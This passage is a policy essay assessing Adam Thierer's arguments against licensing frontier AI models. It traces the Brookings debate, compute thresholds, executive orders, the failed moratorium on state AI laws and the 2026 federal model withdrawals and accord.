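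Thierer's argument is stronger for finished models, because licensing data centres would do little about copies that are already abroad. A trained model is a file of numbers, known as its weights, and takes far less hardware to run than it took to create. Microsoft itself wrote that it is "currently trivial to move model weights across borders".

This helps Thierer less than it seems to. If nobody can control a model after its release, a licence is harder to enforce, but there is also a stronger reason to want one, because the best time to check the model is before release, as Anderljung and colleagues argue.

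Licensing would affect open-source developers most, since they publish their weights on purpose. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley sent the company a critical letter. In R Street's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Thierer calls the letter "a threat made to open source" and says that officials and rival companies both find open developers an easy target. He was right that a strict licence would burden them most, because no open developer could promise the monitoring after release that Microsoft's plan would require.

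### Surveillance

Thierer's June study also objects to the surveillance that enforcement would require. Bostrom had suggested that preventing catastrophe might take surveillance strong enough to intercept destructive acts before they happened. Thierer answers that the same research leads to good and bad uses, so officials would have to monitor scientists constantly and judge everything they did. Researchers would fear for their trade secrets and might drop useful work. He also argues that no international body could persuade every country to admit inspectors, and that if one did, it would hold a frightening amount of power. On his blog, Technology Liberation Front (2023), he described this as swapping a hypothetical existential risk for "a very real existential risk", meaning authoritarian control of computing and science.

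According to a TIME report excerpted in R Street's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer argued against licensing by warning of "Orwellian" surveillance to stop developers from training frontier models without a permit.

That is an exaggeration if the rule resembles Microsoft's. Checking the identity of companies that rent thousands of GPUs is much narrower than monitoring every scientist, and there were few such companies in 2023. The worry becomes more serious over time, because a regulator that keeps lowering its threshold as methods improve has to watch smaller and smaller customers. Banks now check the identity of almost everyone who opens an account. Neither Microsoft nor the senators proposed a limit on how far checks on compute could expand.

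### Rival states

Thierer's last objection is that other countries would keep developing powerful AI despite any restrictions. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons programme. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, did not join the 1997 treaty banning landmines. He grants that the world's nuclear arsenal fell from over 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, but notes that this may be partly because bombs are expensive to make. Cost does not limit software in the same way. A country that held back might only replace the danger from its own AI with danger from an enemy's.

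Thierer adds that governments were racing to buy computing power. Britain, for example, had just set aside £900 million for AI research computing and a new supercomputer. This is a fair point against a worldwide cap on compute, but not against licences, because a government can buy more computing power and still require a licence to use it.

The treaty record is a stronger argument against a global regulator than against an American licence, which could reduce the danger from American models whether or not China copied it. A licence would slow development somewhat, and it would help less if foreign models with the same capabilities were freely available. Microsoft accepted that domestic rules alone would not be enough.

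### The Brookings debate

Thierer put these arguments to two supporters of regulation at the Brookings panel on 14 September. Anton Korinek, an economist and another co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, moderated. Hadfield spoke first and argued for registration. She said that a company has to register before it can do business in a state, and that the same could apply to large models and perhaps to large data centres.

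Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, gave a different reason for common rules. AI companies would like to be more careful, he said, but any company that slows down alone loses ground to less scrupulous rivals. He thought OpenAI had behaved more responsibly than most but still had to seek capital and stay at the frontier. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic with a stronger focus on safety, and competition then pushed Anthropic to behave in much the same way. Thierer prefers to rely on voluntary standards and reputation, which are weakest in this situation, and he did not really answer the point. He did say that the voluntary promises companies make to the White House are "not really all that voluntary", because companies make them under the threat of regulation.

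Thierer opened by warning that AI policy was turning into "an all-out war on computation". He said the United States had only 118 of the world's top 500 supercomputers, while its rival China had 227. The United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon-180B, an open model with 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It had overtaken Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Thierer thought Washington could perhaps control Meta, but he did not see how it could control the Emirates.

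Hadfield, too, said governments should not "immediately be jumping to licensing regimes", because nobody yet knew which guardrails to impose. Her position was close to that of Thierer, who had just accepted some forms of registration.

Hendrycks disputed the supercomputer counts, saying they mostly reflected machines built on central processing units (CPUs), which matter little for AI. He said American companies dominated in GPUs and the United States had substantial influence over their supply. If other countries were producing fairly powerful models, he argued, that was a reason to regulate compute while the United States still had that influence.

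Thierer used his remaining minute to discuss transparency. He would not argue against it in general, and thought "a certain amount" was practical once policymakers had dealt with trade secrets and security. He did not answer the point about GPUs.

Hendrycks made the stronger argument on chips. Thierer's figures were also years out of date, as the Top500 list of June 2023 had 150 American machines and 134 Chinese ones. Falcon was a poor example too, because its developers say they trained it on up to 4,096 GPUs in Amazon's cloud. An American company was supplying the compute, so the US government could have learned of the project before it was finished through a customer check like the one Microsoft proposed.

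### Compute and foreign models since 2023

Thierer told the panel that he had seen no concrete measure for deciding which models to regulate. The European Union soon adopted one. Its AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. When Lawfare described this threshold, it covered three or four systems, including GPT-4. In comments to a California working group, LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommended combining them with capability tests, which is roughly what Microsoft had suggested.

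A filter of this kind is workable, but it can miss important models. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴

That is well under half the European threshold. A stronger example is R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, which is also far below the threshold.

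Thierer's prediction about open models abroad held up well. A rival country produced a model close to the best American ones and gave it away, and no American licence could have prevented it. An American developer who needed a permit to publish something similar would have had good reason to object.

Thierer's claim that compute is too hard to control has held up less well. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American export rules. In 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chips are harder to hide than code, but they can still be smuggled. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

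Control over a finished model depends on who holds the weights. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide. Anthropic could comply because customers used those models through its service. DeepSeek could not have withdrawn R1 this way, since anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

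## What federal policy did after 2023

By early December 2026 Congress had neither required a licence for frontier models nor created an agency to issue one. That is what Thierer had advised, but Congress leaves most proposals unpassed whatever think tanks say about them. Three kinds of evidence bear on how much he contributed, from weakest to strongest:

- Agreement: a policy matched his view. Many other people usually held the same view, so this proves little.
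- Access: officials invited him to testify or cited his work. This counts for more, although committees tend to invite witnesses who already agree with them.
- Credit: a document, or someone who took part, names him as a cause of the change.

### Biden's executive order

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not create a licence; its reporting rule was closer to registration.

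Thierer criticised the order the day it came out, and on 21 March 2024 he testified against it before a House subcommittee. The White House had relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the 1950s. Thierer's main objection was that the White House had turned a law for encouraging production into one for curtailing it. He also complained that the order pushed the FTC to police AI more aggressively without express authority from Congress. The Act does let a president collect information from companies, so the reporting rule had a firmer legal basis than he acknowledged, although Congress wrote the law with military supplies in mind.

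Thierer went further and told the subcommittee that the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". A duty to report does not treat them that way, and six months earlier he had told the Brookings audience that he could accept some kinds of registration. His complaint is more convincing as an objection to who made the rule.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and three days later signed his own to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, welcomed the new administration's statements as "a much-needed course-correction". He had noted in a footnote to his 2024 testimony that a different president can change an executive order "with the stroke of a pen".

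Thierer agreed with the Republicans who opposed Biden's AI executive order and had access to them, but that doesn't show he caused its repeal. The House hearing was called "White House Overreach on AI", which suggests its Republican organisers had already made up their minds when they invited him. By then, twenty state attorneys general had written to the Commerce Department against the order, and the foundation of Americans for Prosperity had filed a lawsuit. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised repeal, and the election decided the outcome. If Kamala Harris had won, the order would very probably have survived regardless of Thierer's arguments.

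### Altman's reversal

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified again in the Senate, this time before the Commerce Committee. In the exchange that drew most attention, the chairman, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman, who had called for AI licensing in his Senate testimony two years earlier, replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Microsoft's Brad Smith, who had endorsed the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing plan in 2023, agreed and warned against "pre-approval requirements" (Lima-Strong 2025, in *Transcript*).

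Cruz's wording encouraged that answer, and Altman did not reject all regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good", though he had become more afraid of it going too far. But he was less enthusiastic than the other three witnesses even about voluntary standards. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set them, the others all said yes, while Altman said it could be helpful but he didn't think it was needed. Schatz said he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style preapproval.

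Thierer's warning about regulatory capture rests partly on the claim that large firms ask for licensing to keep out rivals. The 2025 hearing weakens that claim, though it isn't evidence of how agencies behave. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by then, so OpenAI had a larger business to protect than in 2023 and should have wanted licensing more if the claim were right. Google and Anthropic had not wanted licensing even in 2023.

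A better explanation may be that companies ask for the lightest rules they expect to get. In 2023 senators were alarmed, and OpenAI may have seen a licence it could help design as a good outcome. In 2025 the White House was not proposing a licence. Altman may also have changed his mind, which is roughly how he explained it to Schatz. Either way, Thierer was right to distrust the leading companies' enthusiasm for licensing, which was a poor guide to what they would want next.

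Little connects Thierer to the reversal. Cruz opened the hearing with a history much like the one Thierer tells, in which Congress left the internet alone in the 1990s, paused state internet taxes in 1998, and the industry flourished. A year earlier, Thierer had used the 1998 law as a model for AI. But many American critics of technology regulation tell the same history, and the most visible pressure at the hearing was competition with China. Cruz asked every witness which country was winning, and Altman said the American lead was "not a huge amount of time".

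### The moratorium on state AI laws

The best evidence of Thierer's influence comes from the campaign for a "learning period" on AI regulation, which was not mainly about federal licensing. He called for such a period in an essay published on 29 May 2024, which he attached to his testimony before Congress's Joint Economic Committee six days later. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Thierer (2024) argued that a pause would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow and give policymakers time to find out which problems needed new rules. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply.

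Thierer offered two precedents for his learning period. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce, and a 2004 law restrained federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. The spaceflight law's learning period limits rules on the safety of the people on board, but companies still need a federal licence to launch. That makes it an awkward model for Thierer, who wanted his learning period to rule out licensing.

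In April 2025 he took the idea to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Thierer counted more than 900 AI bills across the country in the first three months of that year, against 743 in all of 2024. At a minimum, he wanted to stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, as California's legislature had tried to do with a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that the governor vetoed. About five weeks later the same committee released a ten-year moratorium as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quotes its main clause, which differed a good deal from his plan:

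| | Thierer's essay, May 2024 | House text, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New federal AI regulator | Forbids one | No restriction |
| New licensing schemes | Forbids them | Stops state schemes only |
| State and local AI laws | Overrides those that disrupt a national market, with exceptions such as education, insurance and law enforcement | Stops states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions |
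| Length | Not given | 10 years |

The House had kept the restrictions on states but left out those on the federal government, so Congress could have passed this moratorium and still licensed frontier models. Preemption settles which government makes the rules, whereas the 2023 argument was about what the rules should require. A large company might well prefer a single federal licence to fifty sets of state laws, and a conservative who distrusts Washington might oppose both the licence and preemption. The moratorium's progress and defeat are therefore weak evidence about support for a federal licence.

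Several journalists credit Thierer with the idea of a moratorium on state AI laws. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that he "first proposed the idea". Lichfield (2025) also credits him in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*. Thierer made the same claim in an interview for *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, a press report that his employer, the R Street Institute, reposted. He said he had not written any of the language before Congress. None of these accounts quotes a member of Congress or an aide who got the idea from him.

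The timing of Thierer's filing suggests that he may have influenced the moratorium, and he had access to the committee. He testified to one of its subcommittees on 21 May, the day before the House passed the bill, but the committee had already approved the moratorium by then, so that testimony cannot explain how it got into the bill. His written statements also quote the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, at length, but this is as consistent with a shared outlook as with Thierer having persuaded him. Thierer probably deserves credit for getting the idea discussed, but not for the moratorium's text or the votes behind it.

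Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of WIRED, objected that the House version was much broader than Thierer's. He wrote that most state AI laws restrict how people use AI, such as by banning AI-generated deepfakes in political campaigns. He likened such laws to speed limits, as opposed to rules about which cars Ford may build. Thierer had argued since 2023 that law should deal with uses and results rather than design, yet the House text would have blocked many laws of the kind he said he preferred. In his testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer answered that states could still pass technology-neutral laws and enforce the ones they had.

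Lichfield also uses Thierer's own faith in trial and error to argue that, if lawmakers need a learning period, they would learn more from fifty states trying fifty approaches than from a ban on trying. Thierer replied in September 2025 that this doesn't work when one or two big states effectively write the rules for everyone. His reply is convincing for frontier models, because a developer cannot sensibly train a different one for each state, but weak for a law on campaign advertisements.

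### The Senate vote and later attempts at preemption

In the Senate, Cruz changed the moratorium so that states that kept regulating AI would lose federal broadband subsidies. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern the budget. According to R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*, Thierer thought the change would help the moratorium meet that requirement. He saw the budget bill as the realistic way to pass the moratorium, though not the best one.

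On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, which AP reported had divided conservatives. Technology companies, venture capitalists, Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks supported the moratorium. Republican governors and attorneys general, children's safety groups and the Heritage Foundation, where Thierer once worked, opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, joined Cantwell in moving to strike it, pointing out that states had passed protections for children and creators while Congress had not. Thierer blamed "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans. A free-market think tank could do little once the party's populist wing had turned against the industry, even with the White House on its side.

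Thierer (2025) then made a narrower request in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. He told a House Judiciary subcommittee on 18 September that Congress should override state rules on frontier models and on audits for algorithmic bias, but let states continue to punish harmful uses under general laws. He said NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) should oversee the safety and security of frontier models because state officials lacked the technical expertise and classified intelligence to do so. He added that Congress could give NIST and CAISI more authority and money.

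In 2023, Thierer and Chilson treated the benefit of gathering technical experts in one place as minor, but Thierer was now recommending a central body of specialists for frontier models. He still opposed a licence and preferred to build on an existing agency. But he accepted that Congress might consider new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules, which brings him closer to Hadfield's position than he appeared in the arguments at Brookings.

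Republicans tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Trump had called in July for a single federal standard. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance wanted preemption to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. It argues in response that both parties have good reasons to let states protect consumers. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* notes that the June moratorium would have replaced state rules "with nothing", and says any new attempt would probably need to come with real federal rules. Ars Technica's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Republicans abandoned this attempt too.

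Trump acted alone in December 2025, issuing an executive order that told officials to list troublesome state laws for the attorney general to challenge. States with such laws could also lose broadband funding, according to AP. Thierer had suggested in September that the Justice Department might investigate state AI laws that interfered with commerce between states, so the order is consistent with his views here as well, though the broadband condition came from Cruz's bill. An executive order cannot cancel a state law. It can only start lawsuits and withhold money, and the next president can revoke it, as Thierer said of Biden's order.

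### The model withdrawals of June 2026

Six months later the same administration exercised the kind of federal control over AI models that Thierer had warned against for three years. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, reports that the order expressly avoided a formal licensing system. About two weeks later the Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. By Smith's account, officials had first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market, and the company had refused.

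Within weeks, officials also pressed OpenAI to withhold its GPT-5.6 models from the public and limit early access to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions eased in July, when Fable 5 came back online and OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.6 for release on the 9th. The government did not publish the standard it had applied to either company or say which models it would examine next.

Critics called this licensing without a statute. The description fits GPT-5.6 fairly well, because OpenAI delayed the release until officials were satisfied, though no law required it to. The Anthropic case looks more like a product recall, a remedy that Thierer favours. But a recall usually follows a law that defines a defect and lets the manufacturer contest the finding. Export controls have a different purpose, and legal experts doubted that a court would have upheld their use on models that customers reach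 over the internet.

Thierer and Chilson objected within days, in a post that R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) quotes. They disliked Anthropic's support for regulation but thought the intervention "nothing to celebrate". They argued that if the government kept using its export powers without explanation, companies would delay new models and the public would lose useful tools. According to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer also saw a "vibe shift" in the administration and worried about firms out of political favour. To his credit, he criticised an administration he had mostly praised, on behalf of Anthropic, whose policies he opposed.

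Smith drew a different lesson. He thought the government was right to act on what it believed was an urgent risk, and that frontier models need an assessment before release. But he told Nolan that officials "only had one regulatory tool" and that it was the wrong one. He called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said businesses could not plan around it. This position was quite different from the answer he had given Cruz fourteen months earlier.

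Smith has the stronger argument here. In 2023 Thierer wanted the government to exhaust its existing powers before creating new ones. In June 2026 the government used an existing power, and the outcome was less predictable than it would have been under a published licensing rule. Thierer could fairly reply that a licensing statute would give officials the same discretion permanently, and that an administration hostile to one company could abuse a licence just as easily. Published tests and a right of appeal in the statute would reduce that danger but not eliminate it.

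The shutdown is also relevant to Thierer's argument about rival states. Politicians in Europe and Canada took it as a warning about relying on American technology, and Smith conceded that foreign customers would not buy unless they were certain of supply. American companies can therefore lose business abroad if their government has the power to withdraw models, even when officials use it for good reasons.

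The June order ruled out a licensing requirement, as Thierer had urged, but nobody credits him with influencing that decision. When officials thought they faced a serious security risk, they did the opposite of what he advised.

### The Sanders-Casar bill, the accord and the midterms

In late September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. These measures go far beyond anything Altman proposed in 2023.

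Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman replied on 28 September in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They cited forecasts that companies would spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, and said the bill would greatly damage growth, security and free speech. They also accused Sanders of contradicting himself, because he had earlier proposed that the public own half of the leading AI companies and share in their profits, which a pause would shrink.

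The alleged contradiction is weak, because someone who thinks a technology is dangerous can want both to slow it and to have the public share whatever it earns. Their more revealing remark is that "pundits, the press, and policymakers" were now openly discussing many of Sanders's ideas. In 2023 Thierer was arguing against a licence for a handful of models. Three years later, the proposals he was fighting had become more drastic, which makes it hard to say that he had won the argument in Washington.

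The day after their reply, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Formally, this is close to Thierer's 2023 recommendation to the NTIA that the government encourage audits but not require them. But he had also told Brookings that such promises are not really voluntary, and the June withdrawals had made the threat behind them much more concrete.

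Some of the companies then asked for more regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Unlike a licence, this plan would apparently let training go ahead unless the government stopped it. Even so, the proposal is striking because an Anthropic co-founder had called licensing "bad policy" in 2023. Anthropic had meanwhile experienced government control without a statute, which may have made a statute more attractive.

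Sacks, a presidential adviser, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios (2026) in *AI leaders beg*. Thierer had made the same charge against Altman and Microsoft in 2023, but economists and politicians had used the phrase for decades, and Sacks did not need to get it from Thierer. Altman had backed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown, so the leading companies' views had shifted again, sixteen months after the "disastrous" remark.

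Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, which makes hearings on a federal regulator more likely and preemption probably less likely. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In the meantime, the main federal rules for frontier developers will come from the accord, whose minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.
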